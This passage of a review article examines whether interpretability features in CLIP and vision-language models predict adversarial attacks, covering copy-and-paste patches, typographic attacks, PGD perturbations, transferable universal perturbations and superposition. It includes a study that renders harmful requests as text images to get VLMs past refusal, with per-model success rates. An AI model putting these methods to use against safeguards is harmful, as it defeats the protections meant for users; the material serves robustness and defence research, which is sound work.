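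In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with logical formulas such as "A or B, but not C" and used them to make simple copy-and-paste examples that changed a model's answers in predictable ways. But La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) pointed out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that such formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. This is a serious gap for an attack, because a small object pasted into a busy scene may produce only a moderate activation.

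Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, worked in the opposite direction, from attack to description. They adjusted the inner activations of an image generator until its patches made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network took a bee with coloured balls for a fly. To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. This result supports the description because nobody had optimised the photograph, whereas an optimised patch might work through patterns that people overlook.

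The same researchers tried a method based on Carter's to make the network label Indian elephants as African elephants. Synthetic pictures of the target class did not help, because the two animals share most of their features. An attacker needs to know what separates the target class from the true class, and a description of the target class alone may not include this. The evidence for the researchers' own method is also limited. They made four kinds of copy-and-paste attack, tried up to ten natural patches for three of them, and displayed the six most affected pictures out of 50. They describe this evaluation as a proof of concept.

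Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the human interpreter with a search. For each pair of true class and target class, the program

- optimises ten synthetic patches
- compares the network's activations on these patches with its activations on 265,457 natural pictures
- takes the 300 most similar pictures, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class
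- pastes each of them into 50 pictures of the true class and keeps the ten that raise confidence in the target class most.

The search found working patches for all nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 patches it kept, 3,451 (6.9%) caused the intended error at least half the time. The search also found associations that few people would have guessed. For example, pasting a cat into an image of an envelope makes the network label the envelope as a carton, and pasting a young child into an image of a tandem bicycle makes it label the bicycle as a tricycle.

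However, a control that used no interpretation did better. When the researchers cut patches from the centre of pictures of the target class and screened them just as strictly, 10.4% reached the same standard. For example, pasting in a piece of a carton produces the answer "carton" more reliably than pasting in a cat. The search is therefore more useful for discovering unexpected associations than for making strong attacks. The search also depends on the classes being similar. When the researchers tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time.

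### What a CLIP neuron contributes to the image vector

CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so researchers can compare a neuron's effect directly with words. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used this to derive attacks from neurons with very little human judgement.

They first had to measure what a single neuron contributes. What neurons add directly to the final class token is almost the same for every picture. Ablating a neuron doesn't reveal much either, because other neurons carry similar information and make up for the loss. The researchers therefore measured the second-order effect, which is the part of a neuron's output that later attention heads pick up and carry to the class token:

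φ(I) = Σ [pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I)] × [P W w]

The sum runs over all later layers, all heads in those layers, and all tokens i. pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i of image I, and w is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the token. Each later head has its own aᵢ, the attention from the class token to token i, and its own W, the matrix it applies to what it copies. P is the final projection into the shared space.

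Only the first bracket depends on the image. Through any one head, the neuron can push the image vector only along the fixed direction P W w, and the image determines how far. In the 12-layer ViT-B/32, a neuron in layer 9 (counting from 0) is followed by 24 heads, so its second-order effect is a weighted sum of 24 fixed directions.

A single direction turns out to be a good approximation:

φ(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b

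Here r is the main direction of the neuron's largest effects, b is its average effect, and x(I) is a number that depends on the image. In layer 9, one direction accounts for 48% of the variation in second-order effects, compared with 11% for ablation effects. The approximation leaves out about half the variation, but ImageNet accuracy hardly changed when Gandelsman and colleagues substituted it for every neuron's effect in a layer.

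Each neuron also has a large effect on only a few pictures. Accuracy fell only slightly when each neuron's effect was replaced with its average on all pictures except those it affected most, which were fewer than 2% of the total. Accuracy fell markedly when the effect was replaced only on the 100 most affected pictures. An attack through a given neuron therefore has to use one of the few things that activate it strongly.

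A neuron's second-order effect is its contribution to the final sum, and changing the neuron itself can have a smaller effect. Subtracting the second-order effects of all layer 9 neurons lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, but fixing those neurons at their average activation lowered it only to 52.3%, because later layers partly compensated. Adding an object to a picture also changes what later layers do, which the formula doesn't account for.

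### From shared neurons to misleading pictures

To describe a neuron in words, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote its direction as a weighted sum of text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁T(t₁) + γ₂T(t₂) + …

T is CLIP's text encoder, and each t is a word or phrase. A standard algorithm picks a small number of them from a large pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words. One neuron's main words include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the pictures it affects most show both boats and cars. With 128 words or phrases per neuron, the reconstructed directions kept ImageNet accuracy close to the original.

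That result supports the descriptions less than it seems to. The shared space of ViT-B/32 has 512 dimensions, and 128 vectors chosen from 30,000 can approximate almost any direction in it fairly well, even if the words have nothing to do with the neuron. With 128 entries, single words and full image descriptions worked equally well, although image descriptions worked better in shorter lists. The words with the largest weights are more trustworthy than the rest of the list.

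A neuron shared by boats and cars suggests that something from one group could make CLIP answer with the other. To find such cues for a given pair of classes, the researchers computed

v = T(wrong class) − T(true class)

and selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions r were most closely aligned with v, in either sense. Each word j then received the score

score = Σ γⱼ (v · r)

summed over those neurons. Suppose two neurons have v · r values of 0.3 and −0.2, and the weights of "elephant" in their descriptions are 0.5 and −0.1. Its score is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The second neuron counts in favour of the wrong class because both its numbers are negative. Using the difference between two classes also avoids the problem with the elephants, since anything common to both classes cancels out.

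The researchers took the 25 highest-scoring words, removed synonyms of the wrong class, and gave the rest to the language model LLaMA 3, which wrote short scene descriptions that included the true class and as many of the words as possible. An image generator made ten pictures from each of ten descriptions, and the researchers removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the true one. CLIP then classified each remaining picture as one of the two classes. The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified, averaged over three runs.

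| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Neurons described by ablation | Words closest to v | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Averaged over the five tasks, 9.7% of the pictures made using second-order effects fooled CLIP, compared with 2.1% for the words closest to v, 2.0% for descriptions based on ablation, and 0.6% for random neurons. All four methods used the same language model and image generator, so the advantage very likely comes from the choice of words. This is the best-controlled evidence so far that neuron descriptions can improve the prediction of attacks. The evidence is weak for birds and frogs because the standard deviation over the three runs was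 4.5 pictures for second-order effects and 2.9 for the closest words.

The absolute success rates are low. Even with only two possible answers, about nine in ten pictures failed to fool CLIP. Some failures were unrelated to the neurons, since the language model could leave out the true class and the image generator could drop important objects. Others may come from interactions between neurons, which the method ignores. The researchers also published pictures that make CLIP confuse stop signs with yield signs, but they did not report a success rate for these.

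Heat maps show that the added objects contributed most to the errors. That fits the explanation that these objects share neurons with the wrong class, but doesn't establish it, because a heat map locates the misleading part of a picture, not the neurons responsible. Ablating the 100 selected neurons and reclassifying the same pictures would test the explanation more directly.

### Latents with unexpected influence

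Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, worked with latents instead of neurons, training sparse autoencoders with 30,000 latents on the class token after CLIP's last layer. They wanted to know how much each latent contributes to a particular answer as well as what activates it. If y is the similarity of image and prompt and a is a latent's activation, its contribution is approximately

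R = a · ∂y/∂a ≈ a · s · [cos(v, t) − y · cos(v, x)]

where v is now the latent's direction in the shared space, t is the prompt vector, x is the image vector and s is a positive scale factor. The first cosine measures whether the latent points towards the prompt. The second term is there because y depends only on the direction of the image vector, not on its length. Take a picture with y = 0.3 and a latent with cos(v, x) = 0.5. If cos(v, t) is 0.2, the bracket is 0.05 and the latent raises the similarity. If cos(v, t) is 0.1, the bracket is −0.05, and the latent lowers the similarity even though it points slightly towards the prompt.

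Dreyer and colleagues used R to look for latents with more influence than they should have. They first recorded each latent's usual contribution to a class name on about 200 pictures of that class. Then they took pictures of other things that nevertheless scored high for the class name, and flagged any latent that contributed at least three standard deviations more than usual. After reviewing the flagged latents by hand, they listed 232 failures in ViT-B/16:

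- 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat"
- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane"
- 57 involved spurious correlations
- 21 involved writing in the image.

For ViT-B/16 these are diagnoses rather than predictions, because the search started from pictures that already scored too high. They become predictions when the same pictures are tested on other models, as Dreyer and colleagues did with several CLIP versions. Larger models separated the misleading pictures from the true ones better, but the problems persisted. The researchers don't report how many flagged latents they discarded during review, so the share of useful flags is unknown.

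The categories also indicate which failures come from the prompt. Dreyer and colleagues measured the probability that a true picture scores higher than a misleading one. Longer class descriptions with prompt templates raised this probability by 0.15 for ambiguous words and 0.12 for writing in the image, which agrees with Shah's point about prompts. They made no difference for spurious correlations.

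The study's clearest case of a feature leading to an attack concerns skin cancer. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the image vectors of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, to tell melanoma from other lesions. Two of the most influential latents for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink tones in the background. This suggests that reddening a picture should make the classifier miss melanomas. When the researchers increased the red in the test pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, which a general loss of image quality would not explain. An equal increase in green or blue would have been a useful control. Retraining the classifier with random variation along the "red" direction reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from about 21 percentage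 points to 5.

### Failed predictions and informed guesses

Published attacks are often the best of several attempts. In the automated search by Casper and colleagues, 6.9% of all the patches kept worked at least half the time, compared with 19% of the best patches for each pair of classes. Someone who tries ten patches and shows only the best one will therefore seem almost three times as good at predicting errors as someone who has to commit to one. The bee and the traffic light come from a study in which most attacks were given up to ten attempts, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* doesn't report how many attacks failed. Gandelsman and colleagues give success rates out of 100 pictures, but for only five of the 90 possible combinations of true and wrong class in CIFAR-10, and they don't explain why they chose those five.

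The other doubt is whether the features were necessary. A language model told only that CLIP responds to text in images could probably suggest "trash" for a waste container and "meow" for a cat. It would be less likely to suggest a traffic light for turning a bee into a fly, or to predict whether redness counts for or against melanoma in a particular classifier. Features are most useful for finding associations like these, which are specific to one model and don't follow from the meaning of the words.

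None of these studies compares its attacks with such guesses. The closest comparison is with the words nearest to v, which fooled CLIP about a fifth as often as the words from second-order effects. But CLIP's text encoder supplied those words, and a language model free to invent whole scenes, such as a horse on a motorway or a ship on a trailer, might do better.

A fair test would give a language model the two class names and ask it for as many cues as the features supply, before anyone has seen a result. The same image generator would make pictures from both lists, the people removing unsuitable pictures would not know which list each came from, and every attempt would count. The test would also need a new encoder or new pairs of classes, because current language models have probably seen the published attacks in training.

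## Testing feature scores against measured vulnerability

Feature scores could help researchers predict which part of an encoder causes its typographic errors, which images it will get wrong, or which untried attacks will succeed. A score that predicts one of these may not predict the others. For example, a score that identifies the attention heads that carry information about written text may be useless for predicting which of two mislabelled photographs will fool the model. Researchers have tested predictions about parts of the encoder most thoroughly, because anyone with the model's weights can switch a part off and see what changes.

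### Comparing two rankings of the same heads

Liu and colleagues suppressed each head in the last fifth of the layers, one at a time. To suppress a head, they moved all of the class token's attention from the image patches to the class token itself. The head's measured effect is the resulting rise in object accuracy on held-out pictures with added text. A good score should rank the heads in roughly the same order as their measured effects.

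Spearman's rank correlation ρ measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With n heads, and d for the difference between a head's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Take five invented heads:

| Head | Score | Rank by score | Measured effect (points) | Rank by effect | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | +3.0 | 2 | 1 |
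| B | 0.8 | 2 | +4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | −0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0.4 | 4 | +0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.3 | 5 | 0.0 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The agreement is only moderate, but the two highest-scoring heads also have the two largest effects. Precision among the top heads measures this overlap as the share of the k most influential heads that are also among the k highest-scoring ones. Here it is 100% for k = 2. For an engineer who plans to suppress only a few heads, precision matters more than the order of the rest.

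### How well the scores rank heads

The Clarity Score treats a head as text-reading if the images that most activate its latents have little in common. Its ranking of heads correlated with their measured effect at 0.71 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. To measure precision, Liu and colleagues compared the score's top quarter of heads with the most influential quarter, so guessing would score 25%. The Clarity Score reached 83% in ViT-B/16, or five of the six most influential heads, and 46% in ViT-H/14, or 11 of 24.

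These correlations are imprecise because there are only 24 late heads in ViT-B/16 and 96 in ViT-H/14. A standard approximation gives 95% ranges of about 0.4 to 0.9 for ViT-B/16 and 0.2 to 0.55 for ViT-H/14. Computing the score from 50,000 pictures instead of 1,000 raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.71 in ViT-B/16, but only from 0.37 to 0.40 in ViT-H/14. Different random sets of 1,000 pictures give nearly the same ranking, so the weak result in ViT-H/14 is probably not due to a shortage of pictures. The score seems to measure something repeatable that only partly overlaps with a head's role in the attack.

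The same researchers compared several ways of ranking heads. For each method, they suppressed the selected heads together. The last two columns of the table show the resulting gain in accuracy on attacked pictures, in percentage points.

| Ranking method | ρ, B/16 | ρ, H/14 | Group gain, B/16 | Group gain, H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, one encoder per head | 0.71 | 0.40 | +19.1 | +14.9 |
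| Clarity Score, single encoder | 0.49 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| Text Attribution Score, one encoder per head | 0.57 | 0.35 | +12.5 | +15.3 |
| Text Attribution Score, single encoder | 0.58 | 0.34 | +14.4 | +17.6 |
| Gradient ratio, no dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |

The gradient ratio compares a head's attributions on text patches with those on other patches, without learned latents. It ranks heads better than the Text Attribution Score does with a trained dictionary, and about as well as the Clarity Score. With 24 heads, the difference between 0.65 and 0.71 could easily be chance. Someone who can print text at known places on pictures and only wants a ranking therefore gains little from training a dictionary. This favours methods that need no training, such as the random directions of *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept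 Localization*.

The dictionary is still necessary for the Clarity Score, the only method in the table that works without adding text to any picture. It also lets people inspect a high-scoring head by looking at the pictures that activate its latents and checking whether they show book covers and watermarks or something else. Separate encoders for each head matter too, since the Clarity Score's correlation falls sharply when all heads share one.

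A better ranking did not always lead to a better group of heads. In ViT-H/14, the heads chosen by the Text Attribution Score with a single encoder gave the largest gain, although that ranking had a lower correlation than the Clarity Score's. The groups may differ in size, and the reference is also imperfect because it considers only one head at a time.

### Heads that carry the same word

In the earlier photograph of a cat with "goose" written on it, the similarities were 0.26 for the cat and 0.30 for the goose. If two heads each added 0.03 to the goose's similarity, suppressing either one would leave the goose at 0.27, still ahead of the cat, so the answer would stay wrong. Suppressing both would lower the goose to 0.24 and correct the answer. The one-at-a-time test would give both heads an effect of zero, so a score that ranked them highly would look wrong.

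A related problem is self-repair. When Gandelsman and colleagues fixed neurons in CLIP at their average activation, later layers partly compensated, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that such adjustments can make a deleted component seem less important than it was. Liu and colleagues tested only the last two layers of ViT-B/16, which leaves few later components to adjust, so heads with overlapping roles are probably the bigger concern there. Because of both problems, even a perfect list of text-reading heads might not reach a correlation of 1. Suppressing heads in pairs would show how much the overlap matters.

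### Twenty random sets of heads

Suppressing a group of heads could also help regardless of which heads are chosen. To check this, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads for each model from the same late layers, each the same size as the set selected by the Clarity Score. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Attacked: selected heads | Attacked: random mean (standard deviation) | Attacked: best random set | Clean: selected heads | Clean: random mean |
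|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 (12.4) | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 (12.7) | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 (7.0) | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 (9.5) | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 (17.0) | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

A selected set no better than random would beat all 20 random draws on a given model about once in 21 times. The selected set did so on all five models, which is strong evidence that the score contains information about the heads. But on ViT-bigG/14, the margin over the best draw was only 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in the selected set's own gain (95% interval 11.6 to 14.1). The selected heads also reduced clean accuracy the most on that model.

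An engineer with labelled pictures of attacks could try 20 random sets and keep the best one. On the three models where the margin was below three points, this would have recovered nearly as much attacked accuracy as the Clarity Score did. The published ranges do not show how much clean accuracy those best sets lost. The Clarity Score provides a reliable choice without labels, whereas the worst random sets lowered attacked accuracy by up to 46 points and clean accuracy by up to 62.

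Some random sets probably did well because they happened to include text-reading heads. But removing a head can also improve the image vector when there is no attack. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language ViT-B model in turn and measured how well the model found photographs from their captions. The best single removal raised average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. An effect this small cannot explain a gain of 12 points, but it makes a small rise in attacked accuracy weak evidence that a head reads text.

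The random control could also be stricter. The Clarity Score picks heads within each layer, while the random sets were drawn from all the late layers at once. A draw could therefore include most of the heads in one layer, which may account for some of the damage. Using random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests on VLMs, would separate the effect of the choice of heads from that of the choice of layers.

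### Repeated words in the scoring pictures

If the scoring pictures repeat a few words, text latents can get misleadingly high clarity scores. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues computed the score on 2,500 pictures with six kinds of added content. They repeated the calculation using the same top pictures but similarities from DINOv2, the image encoder trained without captions. The table gives the score's correlation with measured effect in each case.

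| Added to the scoring pictures | CLIP, B/16 | CLIP, H/14 | DINOv2, B/16 | DINOv2, H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| One word | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Words from a list of 5 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Words from a list of 100 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| A shape without text | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

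The CLIP version did worst with five words. Clarity was higher for latents whose top pictures concentrated on a single word (correlation 0.80 to 0.90), so text latents looked like object latents. Putting one word on every picture did less harm than using five, probably because it made all the pictures more alike, which also raised the clarity of object latents.

The DINOv2 ranking held up with every kind of added content. The top pictures were the same in both versions, so the latents were still responding to text and only the similarity measure had failed. On pictures without added content, DINOv2 did slightly worse than CLIP, but differences this small mean little with so few heads. The published 95% interval for the zero result in ViT-H/14 runs from −0.04 to 0.06. With 96 heads, the interval should be about ±0.2, so the intervals in this test probably understate the uncertainty.

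### Script without meaning

The Text Attribution Score responds to how writing looks, so scrambled letter shapes and real words rank the heads in much the same order. The scrambled version also predicted measured effects at least as well, with correlations of 0.62 in ViT-B/16 and 0.39 in ViT-H/14, compared with 0.57 and 0.35 for real words.

In ViT-B/16, solid-coloured and blank strips gave correlations of about 0.55 with measured effect, nearly the same as those from printed words. In ViT-H/14, strips without script gave correlations of at most 0.18.

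Some heads must still pass on which word was written, because CLIP classifies the image as "goose" and not just as "something with letters on it". But the score cannot separate those heads from heads that encode only the appearance of lettering, and it does not show which words are dangerous.

### Predicting which image will fail

Detecting text in an image is easier than predicting whether a model will mislabel the image. Hufe and colleagues found that the attention of a single head in ViT-B distinguishes fairly well between pictures with and without printed text. But undefended models label about half the pictures in the typographic test sets correctly, so predicting an error for every picture in these sets would be wrong about half the time.

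Detectors based on latents have the same limit. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) selects the 256 latents that respond more to perturbed images than to clean ones, then flags images that activate unusually many of them. When several layers were combined, precision and recall stayed above 90% in most tests on new kinds of images. A flag means that the image has probably been tampered with, but it doesn't predict whether the model will answer wrongly. The method also works without anyone interpreting the latents.

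Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, came closer to predicting failures, although they used no named features. They printed 579 one-word class names on pictures that OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 had classified correctly. Pictures that the model had classified with high confidence were harder to attack. Attacks also succeeded more often when the word's text vector was already similar to the image vector. To test the second pattern, they paired 579 pictures with the 579 words, using each word once. Pairing them by similarity raised the attack success rate by 21% compared with random pairing.

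The cat and goose example shows why this works. The written word shifted the gap between the two similarities by 0.07. A shift of that size is enough for a label that starts 0.03 behind the cat to overtake it, but not for one that starts 0.15 behind.

The pairs also transferred to InstructBLIP, a VLM that had to choose between the true label and the written one. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 39% with words chosen by similarity and from 62% to 49% with random words. Accuracy without the text was nearly the same for both sets, so the similar pairs were not simply harder to tell apart. Similarity takes almost no compute, which makes it the natural baseline for forecasts based on heads or latents, but nobody has published that comparison.

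### Embedding distance and legible text

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) also forecasts attack success without named features. It reports correlations of −0.71 to −0.93 between text-image distance and attack success across four VLMs (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B). These correlations are generally stronger than the Clarity Score's 0.40 and 0.71, but they come from a different task.

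The researchers turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of black text on a white background and asked each VLM to follow the instructions in the image. An attack succeeded if the model complied. There was no object for the text to compete with, so the model only had to read the request and decide whether to refuse. For each request, a separate embedding model encoded both the picture and the original text, and the distance was

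d = length of (image vector − text vector), with both vectors scaled to length 1

The distance d is related to cosine similarity by d² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. For the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.27 for letters 6 pixels high to 1.09 for letters 28 pixels high, which corresponds to a rise in similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41.

Each correlation is calculated from 12 points, one average for each font size, rather than from 1,000 separate images. The smallest sizes, which the models could hardly read, strongly influence the result. Without the two smallest sizes, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of −0.57 for Qwen3-VL, −0.13 for Mistral, +0.21 for GPT-4o and +0.80 for Claude. Once the text is legible, a smaller distance no longer goes with more successful attacks in three of the four models.

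The distance is no better at identifying which requests will work. Requests from the attack method GPTFuzz had the smallest average distance but never succeeded against GPT-4o as images. Those from another method, TAP, had a larger distance and succeeded 38% of the time. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found strong correlations when they blurred, rotated or otherwise altered the pictures. Heavy blur, for instance, increased the distance and cut Claude's compliance from 18.0% to 0.7%. These correlations, too, mostly reflect whether the model can read the text.

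### Predicting which new attack will work

No one has yet used scores for heads to predict a new attack and then tested the prediction. The closest evidence comes from Gandelsman and colleagues, whose neuron descriptions supplied objects that fooled CLIP more often than simpler word choices did. An attacker could learn from a list of text-reading heads to use text, but that was already known, and the scrambled-letter test shows that the list does not help in choosing the words.

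Liu and colleagues expect the selected heads to respond to new words and ordinary typefaces, but suggest they might not respond to extreme warping, handwriting or very low contrast. Including handwriting is surprising, because the sticky notes in the Disentangling and PAINT sets already have handwritten words on them. Extreme warping and very low contrast remain untested. To predict which styles of writing will still fool the defended model, researchers could measure how strongly each style activates the selected heads, and make their predictions before looking at the model's answers.

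## Optimised patches and small pixel perturbations

People can name the content of written words, pasted objects and misleading backgrounds, so a feature's description can suggest these attacks. An optimised attack instead changes the pixels in whatever way disturbs the model most, and the change may look like coloured noise or be too faint to see. Named features can predict such an attack only if it works through parts of the model that people have described and those descriptions still hold for the attacked image.

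### How a program optimises an attack

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change δ to a picture x that stays within a size limit ε:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a limit of 4 brightness steps out of 255 is written as 4/255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a limit on it allows a few large changes if the others are small.

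The standard way to find a harmful δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ limit, each step computes

new x′ = Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L))

L is the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the true class a low probability. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from the picture, usually with a little random noise.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would increase the loss.
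3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which moves any value outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from the second step.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, ε is 4, α is 1, and the gradient is always positive. The value rises by 1 at each step until it reaches 104, then stays there because ε limits the total change to 4. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) also sets α to a quarter of ε, with 50 steps and five random starts. To obtain a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

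An optimised patch has a limited area, but the pixels inside it can change by any amount. Tom Brown and colleagues described such patches for ordinary image classifiers in 2017. If m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and Δ is the pattern, then

x′ = m · Δ + (1 − m) · x

The attacker adjusts Δ with the gradient, averaged over many pictures.

### One perturbation for many encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single perturbation that would work on any picture, even in encoders the attacker had never used. They optimised it by lowering the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered pictures, which requires no labels. At each step they used a few encoders from a larger pool, favouring those that were still hard to fool. They limited the perturbation to an L∞ norm of 12/255.

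The researchers then tested the result on nine CLIP-type encoders outside the pool and on eight image datasets. They define attack success as the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75% success.

| Encoders in the pool | Success of the perturbation | Success of a patch | Penalty on patch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | not tested | not tested |
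| 16 | 69.2% | 49.9% | 0.00003 |
| 32 | 73.6% | 55.9% | 0.00002 |
| 64 | 75.6% | 96.0% | 0.00001 |

A larger pool clearly makes the perturbation more effective. The method of choosing encoders matters less, since random choice from the pool of 16 already reached 66.9%. The patch results are harder to interpret. The program also learns the patch's shape, and the penalty keeps the patch small. Huang and colleagues lowered this penalty as the pool grew, so the jump to 96.0% may come from a larger patch rather than more encoders.

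Attacks optimised on a single encoder transfer less well. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers optimised patches for infrared images on one CLIP-type encoder and tested them on four. Patches optimised on OpenAI's CLIP succeeded 94 to 100% of the time on that encoder, but 31 to 51% of the time on average across the encoders tested. If that average includes OpenAI's CLIP, the rate for the other three is about 10 to 35%.

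Perturbations made for individual pictures show a similar loss. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that when the task was to find the right caption, three methods using a CLIP vision transformer as the source succeeded 44 to 65% of the time against a convolutional CLIP, but 17 to 28% of the time against ALBEF, an image-text model with a different design. The weakest method's success rate against ALBEF doubled to 35% when the source was a CLIP encoder already fine-tuned to resist perturbations.

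Attacks transfer to some extent, which suggests that the encoders share some weaknesses. These might correspond to features that people could name. Huang and colleagues found that their universal perturbations look like buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering, but CLIP rarely answers with buildings when shown perturbed pictures. The table lists the most common answers OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave to these pictures.

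| Dataset | Most common answer | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| SUN397, a set of scenes | 31% cheese factory | 11% trench |
| Food101 | 17% cheese plate | 15% grilled cheese sandwich |
| ImageNet | 18% jay | 3% dust jacket |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% ray | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 88% ship | 9% airplane |

Predicting "building" from the perturbation's appearance would therefore be wrong. The lettering in it is a more promising clue to its effect. When given perturbed landscapes, VLMs often described book or album covers, and a dust jacket is also a book cover. This suggests that the perturbation works partly through text-reading heads. Applying the same perturbation with those heads switched off would test this, but Huang and colleagues did not try it.

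The training data also affect the pattern. Perturbations made using encoders fine-tuned on aerial photographs looked like aerial photographs. A person could have guessed that from the data without examining any feature.

### Interference between overlapping features

One explanation for these attacks starts from the overlap between features in a model that represents more of them than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is the amount of it in the picture, a later layer that looks for feature j finds

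readout of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can add many features in the proportions that do the most harm.

Here is an invented model with three features in two dimensions. It has to label a picture as a cat or a goose, and it also represents brickwork.

| Feature | Direction | Amount before | Readout before | Amount after | Readout after |
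|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Goose | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Brickwork | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Brickwork overlaps with the goose direction by 0.8 and with the cat direction by −0.6. Each unit of brickwork therefore raises the goose readout by 0.8 and lowers the cat readout by 0.6, which shifts the balance towards goose by 1.4. A unit of goose shifts it by only 1. The best attack changes cat, goose and brickwork in the proportions −1, +1 and +1.4, so it changes brickwork most, even though brickwork has nothing to do with either animal. After the attack, the model classifies the picture as a goose, although the picture still contains almost three times as much cat as goose.

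This change has an L2 size of about 0.51. If brickwork had its own dimension at right angles to the other two, adding it would not help the attacker. The attacker would then need a change of more than 0.71, after which the picture would actually contain more goose than cat.

The overlaps in a real encoder are much smaller, but there are far more of them. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with the goose direction by 0.05. Spreading a change of L2 size ε evenly over them raises the goose readout by ε × √(1,000 × 0.05²), or about 1.6ε, while adding the same amount of goose itself would raise it by only ε. The attack would consist of tiny amounts of 1,000 unrelated features, and no description of a single feature would suggest it. This calculation assumes that the attacker can set each feature separately, but a real attacker controls only pixels.

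### Tests in small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) presents the first experiments on this idea. The researchers trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. They controlled superposition by varying sparsity, because networks pack features more tightly when each one is rarely present. With attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, but the researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

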